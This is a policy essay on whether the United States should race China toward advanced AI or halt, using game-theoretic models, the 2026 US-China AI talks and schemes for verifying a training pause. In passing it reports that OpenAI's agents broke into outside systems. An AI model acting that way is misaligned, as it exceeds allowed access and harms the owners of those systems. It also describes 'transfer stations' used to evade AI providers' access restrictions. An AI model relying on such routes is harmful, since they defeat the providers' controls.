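Anthropic and OpenAI unintentionally began testing China's dependence on American models in September, when they strengthened their defences against distillation. Parekh reports that Chinese researchers say the newest American models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* reported that by late November the two companies had also tightened their limits on using outputs to train outside models.

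An Artificial Analysis ranking published by TMTPost on 6 December is an early sign of a wider gap. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, and no Chinese model was in the top ten. But Artificial Analysis had revised its index in late October and added more private tests, so part of the change comes from the new tests. Moonshot could also have collected training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before September.

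The results for 2027 should be more informative. If Chinese models need American outputs to keep up their pace, the gap should keep growing. At half the American speed, Chinese models would fall another six months behind each year, so a gap of five months would grow to 11 months after one year and 17 after two. If distillation is only a shortcut, the gap should widen once, perhaps to the nine months that DeepSeek's researchers guessed, and then stop growing.

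Washington restricted rented chips in November, which has made the test harder to interpret. EconoTimes reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.5, expected that month, may slip to 2027, and that Moonshot may go 12 months or longer between major models instead of about six. A shortage of either chips or outputs from American models could explain such delays.

Comparing companies would help to separate the two causes. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba and MiniMax distilled far more from Claude than DeepSeek did. If the cause is lost access to American outputs, they should fall behind DeepSeek, especially at coding and agent tasks. If the cause is lost access to chips, Moonshot should suffer badly, since the vast majority of its Nvidia chips were in data centres outside China. It has already scrapped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia.

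Even a clear result would not settle what would happen after an American halt. American companies are still releasing models, so their Chinese rivals can see what works. Some of those rivals can probably still reach Claude through "transfer stations", intermediaries that hide who is using it. If Chinese progress stayed fast in 2027, it might still slow down once there were no new American models to learn from.

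### If China advanced at half speed

scaling01 calls the time China needs to reach the current American level the forward-looking gap. This gap equals the present American lead only if both countries progress at the same steady rate. If the United States stops and China slows down, the gap becomes longer.

Suppose that the United States ends all frontier training on 1 January 2027 with a five-month lead, or about six ECI points. Chinese models had been improving by 14 points a year, the same rate as American ones. Without American help they improve by seven:

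6 points ÷ 7 points per year = 0.86 years, or about ten months

Chinese models would pass the frozen American frontier around the beginning of November 2027. At the end of 2028 they would be about eight points ahead. A longer lead or a sharper slowdown would postpone the crossing:

| American lead at the halt | China at full speed | At half speed | At a quarter of its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |
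| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

An American halt would delay dangerous AI for much longer if China slowed down too. In the earlier example, American companies are 12 months from a dangerous level and China, at full speed, would reach it in 17, so the halt would delay the danger by five months. At half speed China would need 34 months, and the delay would grow to 22, giving safety researchers much more time.

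China might not slow down immediately, because it could still learn from existing American models. If Chinese developers kept their current speed until they caught up and then slowed to half that speed, they would pass the United States after five months and reach the dangerous level after 29 months.

These calculations assume a constant pace. Chinese models could begin to speed up AI research as they approached the dangerous level, which would shorten the remaining time, though a shortage of compute would limit the effect. Beijing could also speed up by pooling the country's chips in a single project once the lead was within reach, or slow down because it no longer feared an American breakthrough.

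## Under what assumptions does withdrawing beat racing?

Withdrawing beats racing if China building advanced AI alone would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a race between the two countries, and if a future led by China would not be much worse than one led by the United States. Withdrawing can also be better if an American halt would make China fairly likely to stop too. Nobody can measure these quantities, but simple models show how large each would have to be.

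### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the think tank RAND, models the race as a game between two identical countries. Each can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by spending less on safety. The first to develop AGI receives a larger prize, but if either country accelerates, both face the added danger.

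Suppose that coming first is worth 10 points and coming second is worth 2. Countries moving at the same pace have an even chance of being first, while a country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance. The American result then depends on how much the danger costs each country:

| What the two countries do | US points if the danger costs 1 | US points if the danger costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
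| Only the United States accelerates | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only China accelerates | 3 | 1 |

If the danger subtracts one point, the United States does better by accelerating whatever China does. The same is true for China, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma: both accelerate and get 5 points, although both would have had 6 if they had held back.

If the danger subtracts three points, the United States does best by holding back when China holds back and accelerating when China accelerates. This is a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a rabbit alone.

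In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > d

where A and B are the values of coming first and second, x is the chance that a country at normal pace beats one that accelerates, and d is the cost of the danger. In the example the left side is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the game changes once the danger costs more than two points.

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt matters most for a treaty. A treaty needs penalties in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by cheating, while in a stag hunt each side only needs to be confident that the other is complying. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay from August 2026, argues that even a modest risk of catastrophe makes the race a stag hunt. If W is the value of victory and D is the harm from catastrophe, a country whose rival holds back should also hold back once the chance of catastrophe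 exceeds W ÷ (W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%.

*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) also compares AI competition to a stag hunt, partly because one country's use of a model does not stop another from using it. The comparison works well for trade and research but less well for a contest over a decisive strategic advantage, which only one country can have.

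Neither game supports withdrawal, because the United States does better by accelerating if China will accelerate anyway, whether the danger subtracts one point or three. This follows from the assumption that one reckless country creates as much danger as two, though Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two might create more. In the example, if American acceleration added more than two points of danger to what China had already created, the United States would do better to hold back even if China raced. The case for withdrawal therefore depends on whether American participation makes a catastrophe more likely or only changes who might cause it.

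### Racing to the precipice

One reason to think that participation adds danger is that competitors cut corners on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between zero and one. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 lowered its score by 0.7 and still runs a 30% risk of disaster.

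The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Enmity ranges from zero, where a team does not care who succeeds, to one, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team then settles on a level of safety that it would want to change only if the others changed theirs.

The most surprising result concerns information. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities that range from zero to two, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

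- 0% if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own
- 33% if each team knows only its own
- 42% if every team knows everyone's

A team that knows no team's score, including its own, has to consider that it may already be far ahead, in which case cutting safety would add danger for no benefit. When every team knows all the scores, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.5 points allows a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% risk of disaster. If enmity falls by half, the same lead allows complete safety, because the team behind no longer finds it worth taking such large risks to catch up.

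More competitors usually increase the risk. When the teams have no information, the risk rises from zero with two teams to 60% with five. An American withdrawal would reduce the number of countries in the race, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba would still compete with one another. They might compete less recklessly than two hostile countries would, since a Chinese company probably does not see another Chinese company's success as a disaster.

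*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about information. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time, and hiding capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can use information to compete but can't respond to a rival's restraint with their own. Knowing a rival's progress is therefore more useful when each side can restrain itself on the condition that the other does too.

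Fudenberg and Koh also find that the firms race when the risk is low. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. At high levels, racing is no longer stable. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

### A worked comparison

The following calculation is illustrative. Its inputs are assumptions, not estimates. An American-led future is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. The other quantities are:

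- r, the chance of catastrophe if both countries race
- c, the chance of catastrophe if only China builds
- p, the chance that the United States wins the race
- v, the value of a Chinese-led future

The expected values are then:

Racing: (1 − r) × (p + (1 − p)v)

Withdrawing: (1 − c) × v

The value of v expresses how much risk of catastrophe someone would accept to avoid a Chinese-led future. Someone with v = 0.9 would accept up to a 10% chance of catastrophe to replace a guaranteed Chinese-led future with an American-led one, while someone with v = 0.5 would accept up to a 50% chance.

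Suppose that the United States has a 90% chance of winning, that racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and that v is 0.9. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.693. Withdrawing is worth 0.9 × (1 − c), which is higher if c, the risk of catastrophe when China builds alone, is below 0.23. That is about a quarter lower than the risk from racing.

If v is 0.5, racing is worth 0.665 and withdrawing is worth at most 0.5, so withdrawing loses even if China is certain to build safely. But if racing carries a 60% risk, its value falls to 0.38, and withdrawing wins if c is below 0.24. With p fixed at 0.9, withdrawing wins under these conditions:

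| | v = 0.9 | v = 0.7 | v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 10% | c below 1% | Never | Never |
| r = 30% | c below 23% | c below 3% | Never |
| r = 60% | c below 56% | c below 45% | c below 24% |

As long as an American-led future is better than a Chinese-led one, withdrawing can beat racing only if c is lower than r. If v is 0.5, r must also be above 47%. If r is 14%, the average risk of a very bad outcome that AI researchers give, and v is 0.9, withdrawing is better only if China alone would carry a risk of about 5% or less.

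The evidence on c is mixed. Without American rivals, Chinese developers would have less reason to hurry, but they would still compete among themselves. Estimates of v depend on whether AI gives its owner power over other countries and whether American institutions could restrain an American owner. *China won't win the AI race*, an essay critical of racing, concedes that carefully chosen values can justify racing if coordination fails, but calls the argument sloppy.

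### If China might stop too

An American halt could persuade China to stop. Let q be the chance that it does, and m the value of a future in which neither country builds superintelligence for now:

Withdrawing: qm + (1 − q)(1 − c)v

If m is 1, a mutual halt is as good as a safe American victory, perhaps because the two countries later build AI together. Someone who thinks a halt would delay medical progress by decades or eventually break down would choose a lower m.

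If c is 25%, withdrawing now can win even with r at 30% and v at 0.5, the case in which it could never win before. China's chance of stopping has to exceed 46% if m is 1, or 68% if m is 0.8.

The requirement is much lower for someone who fears a Chinese-led future less. With v at 0.9, withdrawing wins if q is above 17% when m is 1, or above 37% when m is 0.8, even if China is as likely to cause a catastrophe alone as in a race. But q should include only the extra chance of a Chinese halt that comes from the United States stopping first. If an offer to stop together would be just as likely to persuade Beijing, the United States would gain nothing by withdrawing before it made the offer.

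### A simulation and its critics

In 2024 an online commentator who expected restraint to win tested it with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws uncertain quantities at random many times and averages the results. Extinction was worth 0, and a future led by a multinational AI project was worth 1 on average. The commentator's other main guesses, also averages, were:

| Outcome | Chance of catastrophe | Value if there is no catastrophe |
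|---|---|---|
| The United States wins a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| China builds alone | 15% | 0.85 |
| A multinational project builds | 2% | 1.00 |

Racing came out slightly ahead of withdrawing, at 0.754 to 0.722. The commentator then supposed that the United States gave up racing and tried to persuade China to join a multinational project. This was worth 0.748 with a 10% chance of success, just less than racing, and 0.774 with a 20% chance. By these figures, trying to persuade China equals racing when the chance of success is about 13%.

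A margin of 0.03 is too small to mean much when every input is a guess. The simulation also understated the American advantage. It drew the two countries' completion dates independently from very wide ranges, and the average for racing implies that the United States won only about 53% of the races. The commentator later linked the dates and reported no noticeable change. But if the United States won 90% of the races, racing would be worth 0.83 by the figures in the table, and the multinational project would need a 43% chance of success to justify withdrawing.

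One critic said that the model assumed its conclusion, because it made safety depend mostly on how hard the problem is and little on extra effort. In the simulation, ending the race lowers the risk from a Chinese project by only five percentage points. Another critic objected that China's behaviour in the model did not respond to American choices. The commentator agreed that this was missing and regretted not knowing how to include it.

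Accounting for China's response would not necessarily strengthen the case for withdrawal. Another participant pointed out that Beijing would have less reason to cooperate if it knew that Washington would never respond to competition by competing.

Another commentator's quick model gave the opposite result, that racing destroys about half the expected value of the future. In the model, racing raises America's chance of winning only from about 70% to 75% but cuts the chance of making AI safe from 50% to 25%. A critic replied that the model compares racing with developing more slowly, and that an indefinite American halt would push the chance of winning well below 70%.

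We can still test the safety assumption in the worked comparison. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 75% if both countries race and 50% if China proceeds alone, and the United States would win three races in four. Withdrawing is then better whenever v, the value of a safe Chinese win as a fraction of a safe American one, is above 0.43. The two commentators disagreed mainly about how much racing adds to the danger, and neither had good evidence for a number.

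### How the size of the lead matters

Goldstein and Salib argue that the closer the race, the more sense it makes to cancel it. In their footrace analogy, a runner with a 9.5-mile head start on a ten-mile course should race, but runners who start level should not. In a close race, each country has a serious chance of losing and faces either triumph or ruin, which is a bad gamble for a risk-averse country.

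The worked comparison partly supports them. If the American chance of winning falls from 90% to 50%, with r at 30% and v at 0.9, the risk from China at which withdrawing beats racing rises only from 23% to 26%. With r at 60% and v at 0.5, it rises from 24% to 40%. The comparison leaves out risk aversion, which would make a close race even less attractive.

The two men also consider the objection that AI has momentum, meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the last, as it would be with recursive self-improvement. They reply that evenly matched countries gain the least from a small lead, and that a rival can cancel the gain by investing just as much. This is a good argument for a joint decision to stop investing. But if only one country stopped, the other could build a large and valuable lead unopposed.

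Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that countries are most likely to race when they are nearly level, because a little extra speed can then decide the outcome. In their model, a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that wins after pausing has none. If the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results for two evenly matched countries:

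- A country pauses while its rival races only if catastrophe is about nine times as bad as a safe victory is good.
- A country pauses when its rival also pauses if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad.

This is compatible with the argument for cancelling a close race, because when the countries are level, a joint halt is worth a lot but stopping alone leaves a country much worse off.

A clear leader has more freedom to pause. By the same formulas, a country with a 90% chance of winning on equal terms should pause alone if catastrophe is about as bad as victory is good. Its rival would keep racing unless it thought catastrophe was at least 3.7 times as bad. But in this model, the leader still has about a 67% chance of winning if it pauses while its rival races. The pause Roussel and colleagues describe is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to withdrawal.

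*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) also studies a leader that pauses and then resumes. In an illustrative scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. The risk of catastrophe is 80% if both race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both pause for 12 months.

These figures are encouraging for a temporary American halt, but they assume that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country reaches the model's most advanced level. With a mutual 24-month pause, the risk is 7% under that assumption but 79% if the other country carries on to the same level. A country that withdrew permanently would also give up the chance to arrive first with safer AI.

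### What the models leave out

Nearly all of these models treat each country as a single player with fixed aims, which leaves out changes of government and competition between American companies. Most also include only two competitors, although other countries might enter the race if the United States and China both stopped.

Most of the games offer only a choice between racing and restraint, but a real government could slow down a little, or stop briefly and see what happened. Abraham and colleagues also examine a version in which countries choose repeatedly until one builds AGI. Cooperation is easier to sustain in that version if cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. If AGI seems close, the threat of later punishment deters cheating much less.

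Their list of omissions includes the possibilities that the follower benefits from the leader's work and that small accidents cause a public backlash that slows everyone down. Both would make racing less attractive. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

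The worked comparison counts every safe American-led future as equally good, even one in which a few people use AI to end democratic rule. It also has no separate term for a war over AI, the lives that faster medical progress might save, or the extra time that slower development would give safety researchers. A reader can include war in r and c, but the other effects would change the values assigned to outcomes as well as their probabilities.

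The inputs also depend on one another. If AI is easy to control, both r and c are low, and the main question is who leads. If AI can give one country a decisive advantage, a Chinese-led future may be much worse, but AI that powerful would probably also be harder to control. Lowering v while leaving r unchanged, as the table does, can therefore make racing look better than it is.

Each government acts on its own beliefs about the danger. Washington might think that a race carries a 30% risk of catastrophe while Beijing thinks it carries 3%. If both considered catastrophe nine times as bad as victory was good, the United States would be in a stag hunt and China in a prisoner's dilemma. China would then keep building after an American halt, even if its leaders believed the halt was genuine.

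## Can the United States and China slow down together?

They could, but neither government has agreed to. In 2026 Washington and Beijing set up a dialogue on AI and promised a channel for reporting incidents, but neither limits what anyone may build. If they did agree to a pause, inspectors would probably notice a frontier-scale training run, because it uses so many chips and so much electricity. A small hidden project would be much harder to find, and the longer the pause lasted, the less time the other country would have to respond to one.

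### What the governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China began official talks on AI in September. Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) described them as the first of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. They took place during a round of trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Because AI safety is being discussed alongside tariffs and chips, either side could hold up progress on one to gain something on another.

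Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of the results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with another exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), lists the same two commitments but calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, a term the Chinese list doesn't use. Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In the fact sheet, SI means AI in general, so the two countries did not set up talks specifically about superintelligence.

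The announcements left most of the details open. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. The armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so it was still unsigned when Xi went home. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though it cited a Chinese analyst who said regular contact between officials could make relations more durable.

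On 28 September China's foreign ministry said it was willing to continue the AI dialogue, according to a Xinhua report that day. Within days Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2 October 2026).

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, without explaining what these were. It also reported that they had agreed to maintain their trade truce, but Reuters expected that decision to wait until a December meeting in Miami. The report of agreed guardrails therefore needs better confirmation before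 anyone relies on it.

Other coverage of Shenzhen emphasised disagreement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) drew the same contrast.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described the most specific commitment in a television interview the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Elsewhere in the interview he referred only to "major" military actions, a much narrower promise. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control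 any decision to use nuclear weapons.

| Commitment | Status |
|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Announced by both governments in September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Announced by both governments in September, without published rules |
| Military memorandum on crisis communication | Promised in September, not yet signed then |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Reported from Shenzhen, content unknown |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Described by Bessent after Shenzhen |

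None of the commitments in the table is an agreement to slow down, and the United States and China could honour all of them while racing to build superintelligence. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

### What an incident channel could do

An incident channel could still prevent a mistake from becoming a crisis. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network, the way OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in July, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick explanation through the channel, with enough technical detail for Chinese engineers to check it, would make retaliation less likely.

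*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations, proposes limiting the channel to shared dangers such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by terrorists or criminals. The two countries would use other channels for attacks they blamed on each other. Reporting would be voluntary, and officials would use the channel routinely so that it worked in an emergency. Routine use matters because China has left American calls unanswered before, for example when its defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

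Voluntary reporting makes the channel easier to agree on but of little use for policing a pause, because a cheating government would not report itself. The channel could still give officials practice in sharing sensitive information. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with regular exchanges between technical experts and discussing red lines only after these have built some trust. It also recommends keeping talks on export controls separate, which the two governments did not do in September. This gradual approach is sensible if there are many years to spare, but trust may grow too slowly if AI research is about to speed up sharply.

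### How inspectors could check a pause

Each country would first declare how many AI chips it had and where they were. Inspectors would compare the declaration with the sales records of chip designers and manufacturers, then visit data centres to check serial numbers.

China's declaration would be hard to check. Beijing would have to admit to having restricted Nvidia chips, and Washington doesn't know how many there are. SemiAnalysis's estimate implies a range with a top of one million. If China had that many and hid 2% of them, it would have 20,000 undeclared chips, about as many as DeepSeek uses. Huawei's chips would not appear in American sales records, so inspectors would need access to the factories. There is a precedent in a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, under which American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors did the same at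 a plant in Utah.

China would have its own reason to worry. American companies have at least six times as much compute as Chinese ones, so if both countries hid the same percentage of their compute, the United States would have a much larger secret project.

Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing, since data centres would still be serving customers with existing models. Pre-training needs fast connections between very large groups of chips, and an agreement could ban those connections outside approved sites. At the approved sites, computers could save occasional copies of a model during training. Inspectors could then repeat a small part of the training to check that the company had described it honestly.

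Reinforcement learning would be harder to spot, because a model attempting tasks looks much like one in ordinary use. A company could let a model work on thousands of programming problems, save the successful attempts and use them later to improve the model. To catch this, inspectors would need to check whether a model's weights had changed, without being able to copy them. Engineers would have to develop equipment that both governments trusted to do this.

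Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared sites using satellite images, electricity records, purchases of cooling equipment and reports from defectors. Larger sites are easier to find. A cluster of 235,000 of Nvidia's best chips would be enough for a frontier training run. At 2 kilowatts a chip, it would draw about 470 megawatts, roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. A cluster of 20,000 chips would draw about 40 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary factory.

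Better algorithms would gradually make the smaller cluster more dangerous. If the compute needed for a given capability kept halving every eight months, 20,000 chips could eventually do what 235,000 can do today:

235,000 ÷ 20,000 = 11.75, or about 3.6 halvings

3.6 halvings × 8 months = about 28 months

Progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work at scale. An agreement could also ban research on more efficient training, but a few people with a few hundred chips can do much of this work, and satellites would not detect them. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers, who would face much greater risks in China than in the United States.

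Inspections could threaten security. A list of data centres would show an enemy what to bomb, and visits could reveal military work. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can make a country less safe. For AI, governments could reduce this risk by moving permitted training to a few sites built for inspection, away from classified work.

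A verified halt to frontier-scale training therefore looks achievable if both governments want it, even though it does not seem possible to verify that nobody anywhere is making progress. Verification would have to be good enough for a country to detect a secret project in time to respond.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios about advanced AI, has proposed an agreement called Plan A. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would continue developing AI until 2035, pause when it matched top human experts, and resume in 2040.

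During the pause, each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Companies could train models only in audited clusters, and research would be open to scrutiny. Safety researchers would have five years to study AI that was already very capable, which answers the objection that a pause now would waste time on models too weak to teach them much about the dangerous ones.

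If powerful AI is as close as Amodei thinks it may be, an agreement in 2029 could come too late. Even if it came in time, it would have to last through the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 before the restart. A treaty approved by the Senate would be harder to abandon than an executive agreement, but a president could probably still withdraw from it.

Plan A also allows both countries to build AI as capable as top human experts before they pause. That would give them many of AI's medical and economic benefits, but any secret project would have such AI to help with its research.

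### Why an agreement has a clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan asks how long such a pause could hold. During a pause, both countries' models stay the same but their data centres keep growing. A country that started cheating in the second year would have more compute than one that started in the first, so it would need less time to catch up with the best existing models. The gap between the two countries' models could look unchanged while the time to respond to cheating ran out.

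In Gan's scenario, the follower is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from what it learns from the leader. Compute doubles every six months, but the follower's research capacity doubles only every 12 months because extra compute has diminishing returns.

Gan then asks whether cheating would pay. In the example, each country gives its own survival a value of 1 and full control over the future a further 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country builds, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Building costs 0.8 points and pausing costs 0.2. If the countries share control equally when they both pause or both race, the results for each are:

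- Both pause: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- It cheats and the other country does not respond in time: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- Both race: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0

If the other country catches the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up racing. Where q is the chance of being caught, cheating stops being worthwhile when:

1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) = 2.5, so q = 32%

Inspectors therefore need to catch a cheat before the follower catches up, though they don't need to be certain of doing so. The less time they have, the more intensive the monitoring must be. Pausing together is worth 1.5 points more than racing, so neither country will accept monitoring that takes away more than that.

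| Months into the pause | Time a secret project needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.9 points |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.0 points |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.2 points |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.5 points |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.8 points |

The burden of monitoring reaches the limit of 1.5 points after 18.9 months, when a secret project would need 6.9 months to catch up. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than accept the burden.

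In the model, a 32% chance of being caught is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a project that went ahead anyway would succeed 68% of the time, a risk few defence ministries would tolerate. To catch 90% of secret projects in time, even at the start of the pause, the monitoring burden would have to be about 5.2 points, more than three times what either country would accept. The paper's dates are therefore probably too optimistic for governments that want security against a reckless rival as well as a rational one.

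In another respect, the model's results may be too pessimistic. The model counts being overtaken as a strategic defeat, but in the simulation the leader restarts after a 36-month pause and still reaches the most advanced level first. Cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it for cyberattacks.

The numbers also depend on how dangerous a race would be. In the example, a race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe. In Gan's separate simulation the chance is 80%, and the leader would rather keep waiting than answer cheating with a race. The follower would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter it from cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement would then last only until month 10.4. In another simulation, where a race carries a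 28% chance of catastrophe, the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement fails almost immediately.

### What would make a pause last longer

Cheaper monitoring makes the most difference in the paper. A faster restart also helps, because while one country reassembles its staff and data centres, the other pulls ahead.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
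|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Matching safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both countries, and a country that cheats loses this benefit. Inspectors would have to check that the safety research was real, but they could do much of this during the same visits.

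An agreement could also limit new chips, so that the time to respond shrinks more slowly. In the model, that time shrinks mainly because compute keeps growing. A cap on installed compute would remove this main cause, although better algorithms could also shorten the time. A cap would cost much more than a halt to training, because Nvidia would lose most of its growth and companies would have trouble serving more customers with existing models.

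The length of Plan A's pause is a serious problem. The pause would last 60 months, but Gan's example runs only until month 31.8 of a 36-month pause, even with monitoring at half the cost. A secret project under Plan A might need even less time, because Plan A would freeze AI at a much higher level. In the model, AI at the top of the range makes research ten times as fast as AI at the bottom, where the example begins. A shorter pause would be easier to defend if the two governments could renew it only after checking how much time they had to respond.

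The follower also catches up faster when its compute is closer to the leader's. With equal compute, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and an agreement at the original monitoring cost could not begin. China's shortage of chips therefore makes a pause easier to police now than it would be in the 2030s if Huawei succeeded, which is a reason to negotiate early.

### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China build the most powerful AI together in a joint laboratory, instead of each checking that the other has stopped. Neither country would then have to fear a sudden breakthrough by the other, and the laboratory's staff could take as long as they needed for safety tests.

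The laboratory would remove the fear only if there were no other frontier projects. Each country could bring its best researchers home to use what they had learned in a secret project, so the governments would still need to count chips and search for hidden data centres. Cheating might even become more tempting, because in Gan's model a country that secretly advances from an equal position is immediately ahead. If any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring deters it. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress, an agreement between equals holds for about a year.

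A joint laboratory would also give away the American lead before China had given up much in return. The United States would have to share its methods and probably its best chips, which its export controls are meant to keep from China. Congress has resisted cooperation on much less sensitive technology. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special approval.

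Other countries would also have good reason to object, since the two governments would be building a technology that could dominate them. Even if a joint laboratory ended the race, it could still build superintelligence too soon, especially if both leaders wanted results before they left office.

The closest historical precedent is a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international authority, which failed. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. To set up a joint AI laboratory, the United States and China would also have to agree on who gives up what first.

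A laboratory limited to safety would be much easier to set up. Researchers from both countries could test ways of detecting deception or stopping an AI system that ignores instructions. They could use open-weight models that China already publishes, so they would not need access to either country's best models. The laboratory could supply the shared safety research that makes a pause last longer in Gan's model, though it would not slow anyone down by itself. Some of that research would also help companies build better products, so the governments would have to agree on what to share.

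### Contain and verify

"Contain and verify" is a strategy of holding China back first and negotiating afterwards. The United States would tighten export controls, protect its models from theft and distillation, and build a larger lead. It would then offer China an agreement with inspections. Amodei's plan for pacing is similar.

A larger lead would make cheating less dangerous. In Gan's model, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. Halving what it learns from the leader increases that to 14.9 months, and slowing its own research by a quarter increases it to 13.5. Better protection of American methods would therefore be useful in both a race and a pause. China would also have fewer chips to hide.

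But containment can make China less willing to keep an agreement. Gan's main example assumes that each country would get half the control over the future in an open race. If the leader could expect 60%, the follower would value a joint pause less and be more tempted to cheat. If nothing else changed, the agreement would then hold for 2.9 months instead of 18.9. A United States with a commanding lead might find it harder to make a deal that China would honour, unless it promised China a fair share of the benefits.

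Containment also makes inspection harder. China has reason to conceal smuggled chips, and American companies have no record of the chips Huawei makes. If controls speed up the growth of China's own chip industry, the United States will know less about Chinese compute just as the amount becomes more dangerous.

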